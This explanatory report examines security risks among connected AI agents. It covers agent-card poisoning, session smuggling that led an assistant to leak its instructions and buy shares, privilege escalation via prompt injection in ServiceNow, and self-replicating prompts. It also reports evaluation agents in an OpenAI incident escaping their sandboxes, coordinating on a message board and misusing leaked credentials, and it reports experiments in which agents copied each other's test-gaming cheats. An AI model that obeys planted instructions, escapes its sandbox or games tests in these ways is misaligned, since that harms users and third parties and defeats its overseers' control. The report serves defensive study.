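| Two agents took control of the machines holding their sandboxes | Each did so independently, according to OpenAI | Inherited |
| Hundreds of agents could use leaked Hugging Face credentials | The agent that found them could still have used them | Amplified |
| Agents captured part of the command that started the scorer | No agent could have learned this, because each stopped running before the scorer started | Composition-induced |
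| An agent posted under another agent's name | There would have been no other agent to impersonate | Structurally multi-agent |

The amplified category is the hardest to confirm. METR says it is difficult to know without further experiments how hard the group's achievements were, and it could not determine how much the coordination helped or distracted the agents. Nobody has reported running the same agents on the same tasks without a board.

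OpenAI's position fits the inherited and amplified effects, which operators can address by applying familiar defenses more strictly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues have the better case for the other two, because tests of individual agents would not reveal them. Lampson, Saltzer and Schroeder had described nearly everything about the channels themselves by 1975. The larger change is that OpenAI's agents needed no outsider to arrange a channel for them, whereas Lampson's customer could at least ask whose programs to distrust.

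## Channels that agent products open while running

OpenAI's agents had to improvise their channels, but many commercial products have a built-in way for agents to find and call one another. The operator allows connections in general and a model picks each one while the system runs, so these workflows are dynamic or emergent. The channels are authorized, but the people who reviewed the system may never have heard of the agent at the other end.

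Suppose customers keep asking the office when their centrifuges will arrive. The manager lets the mail agent ask the couriers' agents. The office uses a dozen couriers and changes them often, so the manager approves courier agents as a class and leaves the mail agent to find the right one.

### How one agent finds and calls another

Two open standards cover most of what the mail agent needs. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is for delegating work to another agent, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is for using a tool or data source. Google released A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 organizations now support it, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). MCP is older, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP development kits a month.

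An A2A connection starts with an "agent card", a file that gives an agent's name, skills, network address and accepted login methods. Version 1.0 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the courier to make one available. The mail agent can fetch the card from a standard location on the courier's web domain, look it up in a catalog, or read it from its own settings. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* recommends the standard location for public agents, partly because automated crawlers can then find them.

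IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, distinguishes discovery before a task, such as reading a fixed address at startup, from discovery during a task, when the agent searches because a need has come up. A reviewer can read the fixed addresses in advance, but for searches during a task, the reviewer can learn only where the agent will look.

The next step is to match the task to an agent. An agent card describes skills with names, tags and sample requests, but the protocol gives these no formal meaning. As Ghumare points out, matching therefore requires either a routing table that the operator writes or a call to a model. If the office uses a model, the mail agent reads several couriers' cards and picks the one that seems to fit, so a courier can influence the choice by how it words its card.

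To delegate, the mail agent obtains login credentials by a separate route and sends its question to the courier's agent. The courier's agent can answer at once or open a task, with an identifier and a status that the mail agent can check. A task can also pause while the courier's agent asks for more information or for authorization. If the mail agent can't grant the authorization, it can pass the request back to whoever gave it the work, and each agent in a longer chain can do the same. The specification advises against sending the credential along that chain, because every agent on the way could read it.

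Finally, the courier's agent returns a result, such as a delivery date, and the mail agent reads it at the next turn of its loop. For long tasks, the mail agent can register a webhook, an address where the courier's server will post updates. A malicious caller could register an address inside the courier's own network and make the server send requests there. This is server-side request forgery, the kind of weakness OpenAI's agents looked for in Artifactory. The specification recommends that servers refuse private addresses and requires recipients to check that an update is authentic.

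A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The mail agent sees messages, a status and a result, but not the courier agent's tools, its memory or any other agents it called to get the answer. An engineer drawing the office's interaction graph can add an arrow to the courier agent but nothing beyond it, even if the delivery date came from a warehouse's agent that got it from another party's agent.

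### Tools as a way to reach other agents

MCP works in much the same way, with tools in place of agents. A server lists and describes its tools, the model picks one, and the result goes into the agent's record. The current specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), dated July 28, calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can find and call them on its own. It recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call. A server can also tell subscribed clients that its list of tools has changed, so an agent's abilities may change soon after reviewers have checked them.

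Two agents that use the same Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can communicate through it if one can store something there that the other can read. As of the July version, the protocol no longer keeps sessions, according to its changelog. A server that has to keep information between calls instead gives the agent a handle, an identifier that the agent sends back like any other input. That should make stored information easier to spot in logs. But one agent could pass a handle to another, so the server has to check who is using it.

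Combining tools creates new risks. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes an attack that researchers demonstrated with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The calendar server only delivered the event's text, and the code tool caused the damage. Because users routinely combine tools from several servers, the post concludes that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". An office that approves each server separately would therefore overlook the risks of combination, as would one that checks each agent's permissions separately.

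### Forged descriptions and impersonation

The mail agent reads a courier's card before it has any reason to trust the courier. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes research in which instructions planted in a card could make the agent that read it send users' data to an attacker. The agent was vulnerable because the card was placed directly in the model's context, with no firm boundary between a description of an agent and instructions to the model. Developers can treat cards as untrusted input and keep the free text away from any model that can act on it, but the model that chooses between couriers still has to read some information about them.

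An attacker can also pose as a courier the office already uses. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists fake cards that copy a legitimate agent's skills or use a nearly identical name. Ghumare describes a copy that differs from the original only in its network address. The mail agent would then send customers' names and order numbers to the attacker, and might well get a plausible delivery date back.

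The protocol addresses this with digital signatures. The courier converts its card to a standard form and signs it. If anyone alters the card afterward, the signature fails the mail agent's check. In version 1.0, however, signing is optional, and clients "should" verify a signature before they trust a card but are not required to. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of one framework for building agents, explains that developers turn on signing and checking separately. The courier's signatures would therefore not protect the office unless someone had also turned on the check.

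A valid signature does not by itself prove who issued a card, because a forger can sign a forged card with their own key. The specification lets a client fetch the public key from an address given with the signature. If the client accepts any such address, the check shows only that the card and the key belong together. The agents on OpenAI's July message board had the same problem, since their signatures could not show who had first claimed a name. The office would need its own list of couriers' keys, which brings back some of the work that automatic discovery was supposed to save. It would also have to decide which couriers to trust, because planted instructions in a signed card can still do harm.

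The July version of MCP also limits what an impostor can gain. Clients must now use login credentials only with the authorization server that issued them, so an agent lured to a false server should not hand over credentials from the real one.

For now, strangers probably have few chances to exploit forged cards. According to *A2A agent card*, a reference page from the software vendor Lumar, cards were standard inside enterprise platforms in July 2026 but rare on the open web. Inside a company, a forger would first need a way to publish an agent or change the catalog. That is harder than registering a misspelled domain name, but an employee or a compromised agent might manage it.

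### Instructions carried across a session

A remote agent can identify itself truthfully and still be malicious. In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it named agent session smuggling, in which a remote agent sends extra instructions during an open A2A conversation before it delivers the answer. The researchers built a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and buy shares, and a malicious research assistant that supplied market news.

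In one test, the user asked the financial assistant for a briefing on AI market news, and it delegated the task to the research assistant. The research assistant replied with a series of apparently harmless questions that led the financial assistant to disclose its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The smuggled exchange produced all 17 rows in the financial assistant's activity log between the original request and the final answer. In the other test, the research assistant delivered the news but also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered.

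The researchers could follow the exchange because their developer interface displayed every step. They expect that an ordinary chat window would hide it and show the user only the news.

Unit 42 says this is not a vulnerability in A2A and that it has not observed the attack in real use. A2A allows follow-up questions for good reason. In the specification's example, a flight-booking agent has to ask where the customer wants to fly. The protocol does not distinguish honest questions from dishonest ones, so the financial assistant had to judge from their content which ones to answer.

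The researchers considered MCP less exposed because its servers generally handle each call separately and don't use AI models. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because the July version lets an MCP server respond to a call by asking for more information, and the client then retries with the answers. Developers can also put a model behind a tool. Ghumare notes that an A2A agent will usually call MCP servers to do its work, so a single request can involve both protocols.

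The strongest defense Unit 42 proposes is to have a person approve sensitive actions. The approval request should appear somewhere the model cannot write to, such as a push notification, so that a misled agent cannot reword it. This would probably have stopped the share purchase. It would have done less to prevent the leak, because a developer would be unlikely to mark answering a colleague's question as sensitive.

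Unit 42 also suggests recording the purpose of the original request and ending the conversation if later messages stray from it. An order to buy shares is easy to tell from a request for news, but a question about the user's investments could plausibly help tailor a briefing. Signed cards would not have helped if the research assistant had signed its own card, and Unit 42 acknowledges that signed cards don't stop a trusted agent from being subverted.

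### A low-privilege user and a high-privilege agent

Agents inside a single company can find one another too. Agents in Now Assist, a product of the business software company ServiceNow, can recruit other agents when they cannot finish a request alone. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that a user with almost no permissions could use this feature to reach agents acting with an administrator's permissions.

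Three default settings made this possible. The language models available to customers supported agent discovery. ServiceNow automatically put agents that a customer deployed to the same chat assistant into one team, and it marked each newly published agent as discoverable. A component called the orchestrator then searched the team for the agent that seemed best suited to the next task. AppOmni says most users and even administrators don't realize these background components exist.

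Costello set up two standard agents that only an administrator could use. One sorted support tickets into categories, and the other could read and edit records. He also created an ordinary user, who could not read anyone else's tickets, and used that account to submit a ticket containing a prompt injection. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorize the ticket, it read the planted text and had the second agent copy a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and, where email was set up, to send data out of the company.

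Every permission check in this attack worked correctly. Now Assist agents act by default with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, and the administrator was allowed to read and edit both tickets. But someone else had written the instruction, and the system did not take that into account. Wibowo and Polyzos had warned of this danger in systems where an orchestrator assigns the work. A2A leaves developers to handle the same problem. Its servers must authenticate every caller and check what that caller may access, but each agent's developer writes the rules, and the caller's identity doesn't show whose text prompted the call. One possible remedy is authenticated delegation, in which an agent carries proof of whose authority it is using.

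ServiceNow told Costello that the product was working as intended, and updated its documentation. In The Hacker News (2025), Costello agreed that this was not a bug but "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", and he found it alarming for that reason. A company that sets up Now Assist has approved these channels in the sense that it accepted the defaults. Its reviewers could have found them by reading the settings, but not by looking at the workflows its staff designed.

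AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email, so that a person sees each action first. An administrator who had asked only for a category would have good reason to refuse an unexpected edit. The company also advises splitting agents into small teams, each with a single job. A team of twelve has 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs in which one agent can recruit another, while four teams of three have 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The split also has to be based on what each agent can do, because a team of three that included both of Costello's agents would have leaked the same ticket.

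AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this behavior, so it benefits if the problem seems serious. The demonstration is specific enough for customers to check against their own settings.

### Personal agents

ServiceNow's customers have administrators, but OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers or in the cloud, has no central operator. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developers released it in November 2025 and that it has since received more than 330,000 stars on GitHub. Owners talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can use files, a shell, a browser and other applications, and it keeps a long-term memory.

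A component called the gateway passes messages from all the connected services to the same agent, so something the agent reads on one service can influence what it does on another. The effect can also be delayed, because a planted rule that reaches the agent's memory can keep shaping its decisions long after the original message is gone. OpenClaw can also act without a prompt. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, describe its "heartbeat" and its scheduled jobs, which start the agent at set times. A prompt injection may therefore take effect while the owner is asleep.

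Owners add further routes by installing skills, which are packages of instructions and code written by other people. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills had at least one vulnerability, though a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious. They also cite an Oasis Security report that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent on the owner's computer during ordinary browsing, without a browser plugin or any deliberate action by the user.

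Suppose two people each let an OpenClaw agent answer their email. One agent writes to the other about a meeting, gets a reply and answers it. Both owners approved the use of email, but the agents now have a channel that neither owner set up. Each agent can also access its owner's files. The office manager could draw the whole interaction graph, but here each owner knows about only their own agent and a few of its connections, and nobody can see the whole graph.

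### Moltbook and the people behind the posts

In January 2026, many owners sent their AI agents to Moltbook, a new social network where agents were supposed to post while people watched. Agents appeared to found religions and complain about humans, and screenshots spread quickly. But the site had no reliable way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post.

In early February, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was exposed. The site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. Until Moltbook fixed the flaw, Wiz could alter existing posts. An attacker with the same access could have put a prompt injection into a popular post, and every agent that read the thread would have encountered it.

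Ning Li's 2026 paper *The Moltbook Illusion* used the heartbeat to look for human involvement. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who prompts it disrupts that pattern. Li traced six of the episodes that had attracted the most attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

This is good reason to distrust the famous screenshots as evidence of what agents do when left alone, but we can't use it to calculate what share of posts people wrote. Irregular timing suggests that somebody intervened, but that person may have written the post or only told the agent to check the site. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be following its owner's instructions to play a prophet.

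Whether a person or an agent wrote a Moltbook post matters less for security. A post written by a person is not a message between agents, but it is still untrusted text to the agent that reads it, and it is probably more likely to contain something harmful planted by an attacker. The owner of an agent that visits Moltbook needs the same defenses in either case.

### What the security frameworks cover

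In December 2025, OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of the main risks for systems like these. The documented weaknesses all fit somewhere on it, though the protocols' own rules address them unevenly:

| Weakness | Closest OWASP category | Relevant rule in the current protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or poisoned agent cards | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A2A makes signing optional and recommends that clients verify signatures |
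| Impersonation | Insecure inter-agent communication | A2A requires encrypted connections; MCP ties credentials to their issuer |
| Instructions smuggled into a session | Agent goal hijack | A2A requires agents to validate inputs, which does not establish a sender's intent |
| A low-privilege user reaching a high-privilege agent | Identity and privilege abuse | A2A requires access checks but leaves the rules to each developer |

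A team may think to consider impersonation after seeing a category name, but it still has to find out which agents its own agents might call. Products that search for partners during a task have no list of partners in advance, so the team has to record which catalogs they search and the rules for accepting the partners they find.

Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks against their AI-assisted catalogue of threats, and OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3% coverage. The exact figure deserves little weight because it depends on which threats are listed. The comparison also rates only the frameworks' text, so a company could adopt the highest-scoring one and still leave ServiceNow's three defaults on.

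Xu and Chen find a related weakness in the research on defenses. Much of it focuses on protecting one component at a time, but the attacks they review move from the text an agent reads to its actions, then into its stored memory and out to other systems. They also note a shortage of tests that follow an agent over a long period. Such tests would be needed to catch an instruction that sits in memory for a week before taking effect.

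Official standards are at an earlier stage. In its notice on agents, NIST asked for information and set no requirements. Its cybersecurity center followed in February 2026 with a concept paper on how organizations could identify software agents and control what each is authorized to do. Until such work produces a standard, the manager has to decide which couriers' agents to trust, and the courier's developers decide what the mail agent may ask.

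## How instructions and habits spread between connected agents

A malicious instruction from a courier's agent might make the office's mail agent leak one customer's address. If the mail agent repeats the instruction in a note to the database agent, and the database agent repeats it to others, the attacker can affect agents that no courier contacted. Engineers can use reachability to find which agents the instruction could get to. How far it actually spreads depends on what each agent that receives it does with it.

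### What agents pass on

An injected instruction keeps spreading if each agent that reads it copies it to where another agent will read it. Researchers call such an instruction a self-replicating prompt. False information can spread without one, because agents share what they think is useful. For example, agents on OpenAI's July board spread the mistaken belief that there was a second check on flags, although nobody had planted it.

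Agents can also pick up behavior from one another's work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a gap in the automatic grader and used it to pass off an unproven conjecture as proved. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, a sanctioned channel where agents were meant to look for good techniques. Other agents looked there and found fraudulent proofs, and the group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

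### The reproduction number

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. The equivalent for agents is R = k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each affected agent's messages and p is the chance that a reader is affected and passes the content on. An agent that believes a false claim but never repeats it does not add to R.

Suppose a large company has several hundred agents that leave progress notes for one another, and ten of them pick up a planted instruction. If 8 agents read each affected agent's notes and 20% of readers adopt the instruction and repeat it, each affected agent passes it to an average of R = 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 others. If only 4 agents read each affected agent's notes, R = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

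| Round | Newly affected agents, 8 readers each | Newly affected agents, 4 readers each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 26 | 6 |
| 3 | 41 | 5 |
| 4 | 66 | 4 |
| 5 | 105 | 3 |

An instruction can keep spreading only if R is above 1, which here means more than five readers per agent. A new channel can raise R above 1 by adding readers, even if no agent becomes more likely to pick up the instruction. Chance can still end the spread early when only one agent has picked up the instruction. With eight readers per agent, all responding independently, R is 1.6, but the chain dies out about 30% of the time.

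The company is still at risk when the value is below 1. If each agent has four readers, the instruction affects about 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 agents before it disappears, and one of those might be able to make payments.

The model works badly when one board reaches every agent at once. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's July board. If 20% of them act on a post, it affects about 240 agents in one step, and there is hardly a second round because everyone has already seen it. Even if only one reader in a thousand responded, R would start at 1.2. On a board that size, the operator would learn more from p, the share of readers who act on a post, and from how long the post stays up than from whether R is above 1.

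The formula also assumes that p is fixed and that readers respond independently. An agent that ignores a claim from one peer may accept it after five peers repeat it, and if a message deceives one copy of a model, it will probably deceive other copies too. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* lists repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure among the factors that shift the threshold. It concludes that operators have to estimate the reproduction number for each deployment and cannot take it from a benchmark.

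### Self-replicating prompts, 2024 to 2026

The early demonstrations date from 2024. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing that self-replicating prompts could spread through applications built on language models. Morris II spread among email assistants that stored incoming mail and retrieved it when writing new messages. Prompt Infection passed malicious instructions between models in direct conversation. Agent Smith used a single image to jailbreak agents, making them ignore their safety training, and the agents then passed the image to others.

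Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that in some of this early work the storage system copied the text or image exactly, so the attacker did not have to persuade any agent to repeat it. That left open whether newer models would repeat an instruction if the system did not copy it automatically.

Several groups have since found that injected instructions can spread between agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) attacked a widely used agent framework running on five different models. The attack started from a single message, survived restarts, and spread to each new agent that an affected agent met. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar finding by GPT-Red, a model trained to find vulnerabilities in its other models (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied injected text into their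 own emails and files, though OpenAI saw this only in simulations.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how far such an instruction travels between personal assistants connected only by the documents their users exchange. The researchers planted it in one document and ran 36 simulated workflows, each with 3 to 12 assistants. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 38% of assistants stored the attacker's goal in memory. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% did, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to pass the goal on.

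In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted documents, each assistant affected early affected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This number fell below 1 as fewer unaffected assistants remained. The spread was uneven, as 53% of affected assistants affected nobody and the top 20% caused 69% of the spread. One document directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 cases in that run trace back to it. Wiping the memory of the assistant that wrote it would not have helped, because the document was still in circulation.

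The number of affected assistants rose roughly in a straight line, by about one every two time steps, even though an R of 2 suggests exponential growth. An assistant that read an affected document usually adopted the goal, but most documents that unaffected assistants read were clean. The rate at which users exchanged files therefore limited the spread more than the assistants' resistance did.

These values of R are probably higher than they would be in a real workplace. All the assistants in a given simulation used the same model, and the researchers tuned the attack to each model separately. Tuning it for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development jobs, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version of the attack also needed assistants to contact an outside server that restored damaged copies of the instruction, and strict egress controls would block that contact.

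### Ideas that change as they spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested content that works by persuasion, including ideologies such as AI supremacy and a love of whales. In one set of experiments, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, so an idea could survive only in their files. Agents that saved the idea in the file that becomes part of their instructions at startup affected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate fell to 17% for agents that used any other file, mostly because they didn't try to pass the idea on after startup. To keep growing, the idea would therefore need about two contacts per agent in the first case and about six in the second (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8 and 1 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 5.9).

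Some messages kept spreading after they had lost their original meaning. One about American dominance, for instance, turned into a message about agents' dependence on a particular type of computer infrastructure. Each agent had retold it in its own words, often in a form the next agent would accept more easily. The versions that stayed intact longest included an instruction to copy the text exactly.

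Models differed in how susceptible they were, and capability alone does not explain the differences. When the content was an instruction to perform an action, such as running an install script, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread it, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread, and some warned agents persuaded affected agents to delete the idea.

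The researchers also built a local copy of Moltbook and failed to make an idea spread through its posts by persuasion alone. They found no evidence that an idea had spread very successfully on the real site either. Agents there trusted messages less, and unrelated posts diluted them. So persuasion can spread an idea through a chain of agents, but so far it has needed a cooperative setting and a carefully developed message.

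### Cheating that spreads by example

Cheating can spread without a carefully developed message. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions recorded before the agents ran. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct solution always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

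GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% somewhat overstates the influence of teammates, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated (44%) with no example to copy. A better comparison plants either no accepted cheat or one in the record:

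| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

This is strong evidence that one example can change what an agent does, but the effect does not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them code that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code in the record stayed the same. But rejecting a cheat and leaving it where other agents can read it still shows them how to do it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record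 still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82% if it was labelled "accepted".

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one). But when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit seems to spread mainly through the conversation itself, so replacing an agent and deleting the old examples could remove most of it.

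### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. In the networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

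Copying cannot explain all of this. Each network had 256 − 1 − 64 = 191 agents that were free to choose, and 11% of them is about 21, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheats must have started independently. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. Some agents in the networks may therefore have cheated because they repeatedly saw honest work fail, and others may then have copied them.

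The networks also worked on a second problem, and none of the 3,055 agents working on it cheated. The evidence that cheating spreads through a large network therefore comes from one programming problem and one model.

### Why hard tasks help cheating spread

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) worked out when cheating grows from one generation of agents to the next. In their experiments, each agent read k earlier solutions that had passed an automatic test and then wrote its own. They define θ₁ as the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among the k solutions, and u₀ as the chance that it passes the test after seeing none.

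Suppose a small fraction x of the passing solutions are cheats. An agent then has a chance of about kx of seeing one, so it produces a new cheat with a probability of about kxθ₁. It produces some passing solution with a probability of about u₀. The fraction of cheats in the next generation is therefore about kθ₁x/u₀, which gives a reproduction number of:

R = kθ₁/u₀

Suppose, as an invented example, that k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1. On easy tasks, where agents pass 80% of the time, R = 0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.6 and cheating fades. On hard tasks, where they pass 25% of the time, R = 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 and cheating grows. Honest solutions displace cheats only if agents can produce enough of them. In July, OpenAI's agents were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had solved, so there were few honest solutions to displace the cheats.

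Hu and colleagues found that, on hard tasks, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro could increase along a chain of agents even after the original cheater had left. Code comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive.

As in Vaid's study, models differed widely, but they ranked in a different order. After seeing ten solutions from an agent trained to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When GPT-5.5 had seen ten solutions from the same agent, failed its first attempt, and could try again with feedback, it cheated in about 25% of cases. An operator can't assume that a model that resists one kind of example will resist another.

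### Which arrangements of agents did better

Operators can also choose how to divide the work and which agents communicate with each other. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared 13 such arrangements on browser, desktop and code generation tasks. They measured how often a malicious user could get a harmful task completed, rather than contagion between agents.

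In a star, an orchestrator gives instructions to specialists that don't talk to one another. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, all the agents can talk directly. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks completed when every agent used GPT-4o, with four specialists in each group:

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
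| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

On browser tasks, the mesh was best at resisting harmful requests. Hagag and colleagues suggest that its agents could all see the whole request and refuse it, whereas a specialist in the star saw only a harmless-looking step such as a click. The mesh completed 81% of legitimate tasks, compared with 98% for the star, but giving its agents a shared memory raised that to 98%, with harmful completions at 8%. On code tasks, the chain did worst, possibly because a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

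No arrangement was best everywhere. The desktop results are too limited to rank the arrangements, since there were only 44 harmful tasks and the star and the chain differed by three. In some cases, a model's safety training mattered more than the arrangement. GPT-5.4, for example, completed none of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement.

An arrangement of agents that resists a malicious user may still spread a bad instruction quickly. In a four-agent mesh, each agent has three readers, so an instruction can start to grow once p exceeds one third. In a chain, each agent has one reader, so R can never exceed 1. Similarly, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that in teams of six coding agents, ideas spread far less when the first affected agent could contact only one teammate than when it could contact all of them. Long-range links may also matter. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34%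 of agents when links were random and 26% when neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

### When agents choose their own connections

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which connections were possible. Their measurements of how a model responds to a message should carry over fairly well to other networks, because a model that copies an accepted cheat will probably do so wherever it finds one. The number of readers, k, is less likely to carry over to networks where agents can change who reads what.

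Hu and colleagues found one way it could rise. They had an orchestrator assign each task to one of four coding agents based on the agents' past results. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent, because the cheater's record of passed tests looked better. If agents share their code, the cheater's work reaches more readers. In the invented company, where each agent has four readers and R is 0.8, a planted habit that doubled its carriers' readers to eight would raise R to 1.6.

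Affected agents may also cut off those that resist. In a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some Gemini 3 Flash agents that had adopted a harmful ideology planned to isolate teammates that had not. One told the others to ignore or overwrite anything a silent teammate sent unless it acknowledged the cause. Isolating these teammates could remove agents that might otherwise warn the rest.

Agents that choose what to read may also differ from the average agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the July board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The rush to join the attack on Hugging Face may therefore be weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would have responded to the same messages.

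Researchers could test the effect of choice by repeating Vaid's network experiment and letting agents pick whose code to read. If agents picked the neighbours whose code passed the most tests, cheaters would gain readers in every round, because only cheating could pass the faulty test.

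## Detecting channels that nobody declared

Suppose the office manager suspects that the database agent and the coding agent are influencing each other through the package mirror. The diagram shows no such link, so the manager has to look for evidence while the agents work. There might be some in the mirror's logs or in the text of anything the agents leave there. The manager could also check which agents act on what others wrote, or read the agents' reasoning.

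OpenAI had evidence of all four kinds in 2026, and its staff came across the agents' message board at least twice before the attack on Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI describes four occasions when its staff or its monitoring tools picked up the agents' activity:

| Date | Warning | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team noticed an agent's behavior | Message board activity and forbidden internet access | The board stayed in use |
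| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for network services that respond | Agents using the package cache as a message board and as a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | The cache went down and an alert followed | An unauthorized administrator account, repositories and plugins | Staff took the cache offline and rebuilt it |
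| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests | Agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure | Staff began stopping the evaluation |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Better detection solves the problem of missed warnings, but not the failure to act on them. On June 27, the tool raised an alert and the responders traced it to the board, so more sensors would not have changed their decision. They may have been less alarmed because ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, which makes some suspicious traffic normal during the evaluation.

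OpenAI says that when staff rebuilt the cache on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But one team had seen the board almost six weeks earlier, and responders had seen it the week before. The repairs dealt with a break-in, and agents were using the new cache as a message board a day after evaluations resumed.

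From then on, the company seems not to have noticed what was happening. Its account lists no alert from its own systems between July 5 and July 19, a period that includes the new board's busiest days and the whole attack. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

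Even the July 19 alert did not seem related at first. Responders made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package cache in its own investigation.

### Infrastructure logs

A log records what an agent did, whatever its reasons. The office's mirror might log each request with the sandbox it came from, the item involved and the amount of data. Installing software mostly means downloading packages that exist, so if a sandbox creates empty folders or requests packages that nobody has published, a simple rule can flag it without interpreting the text.

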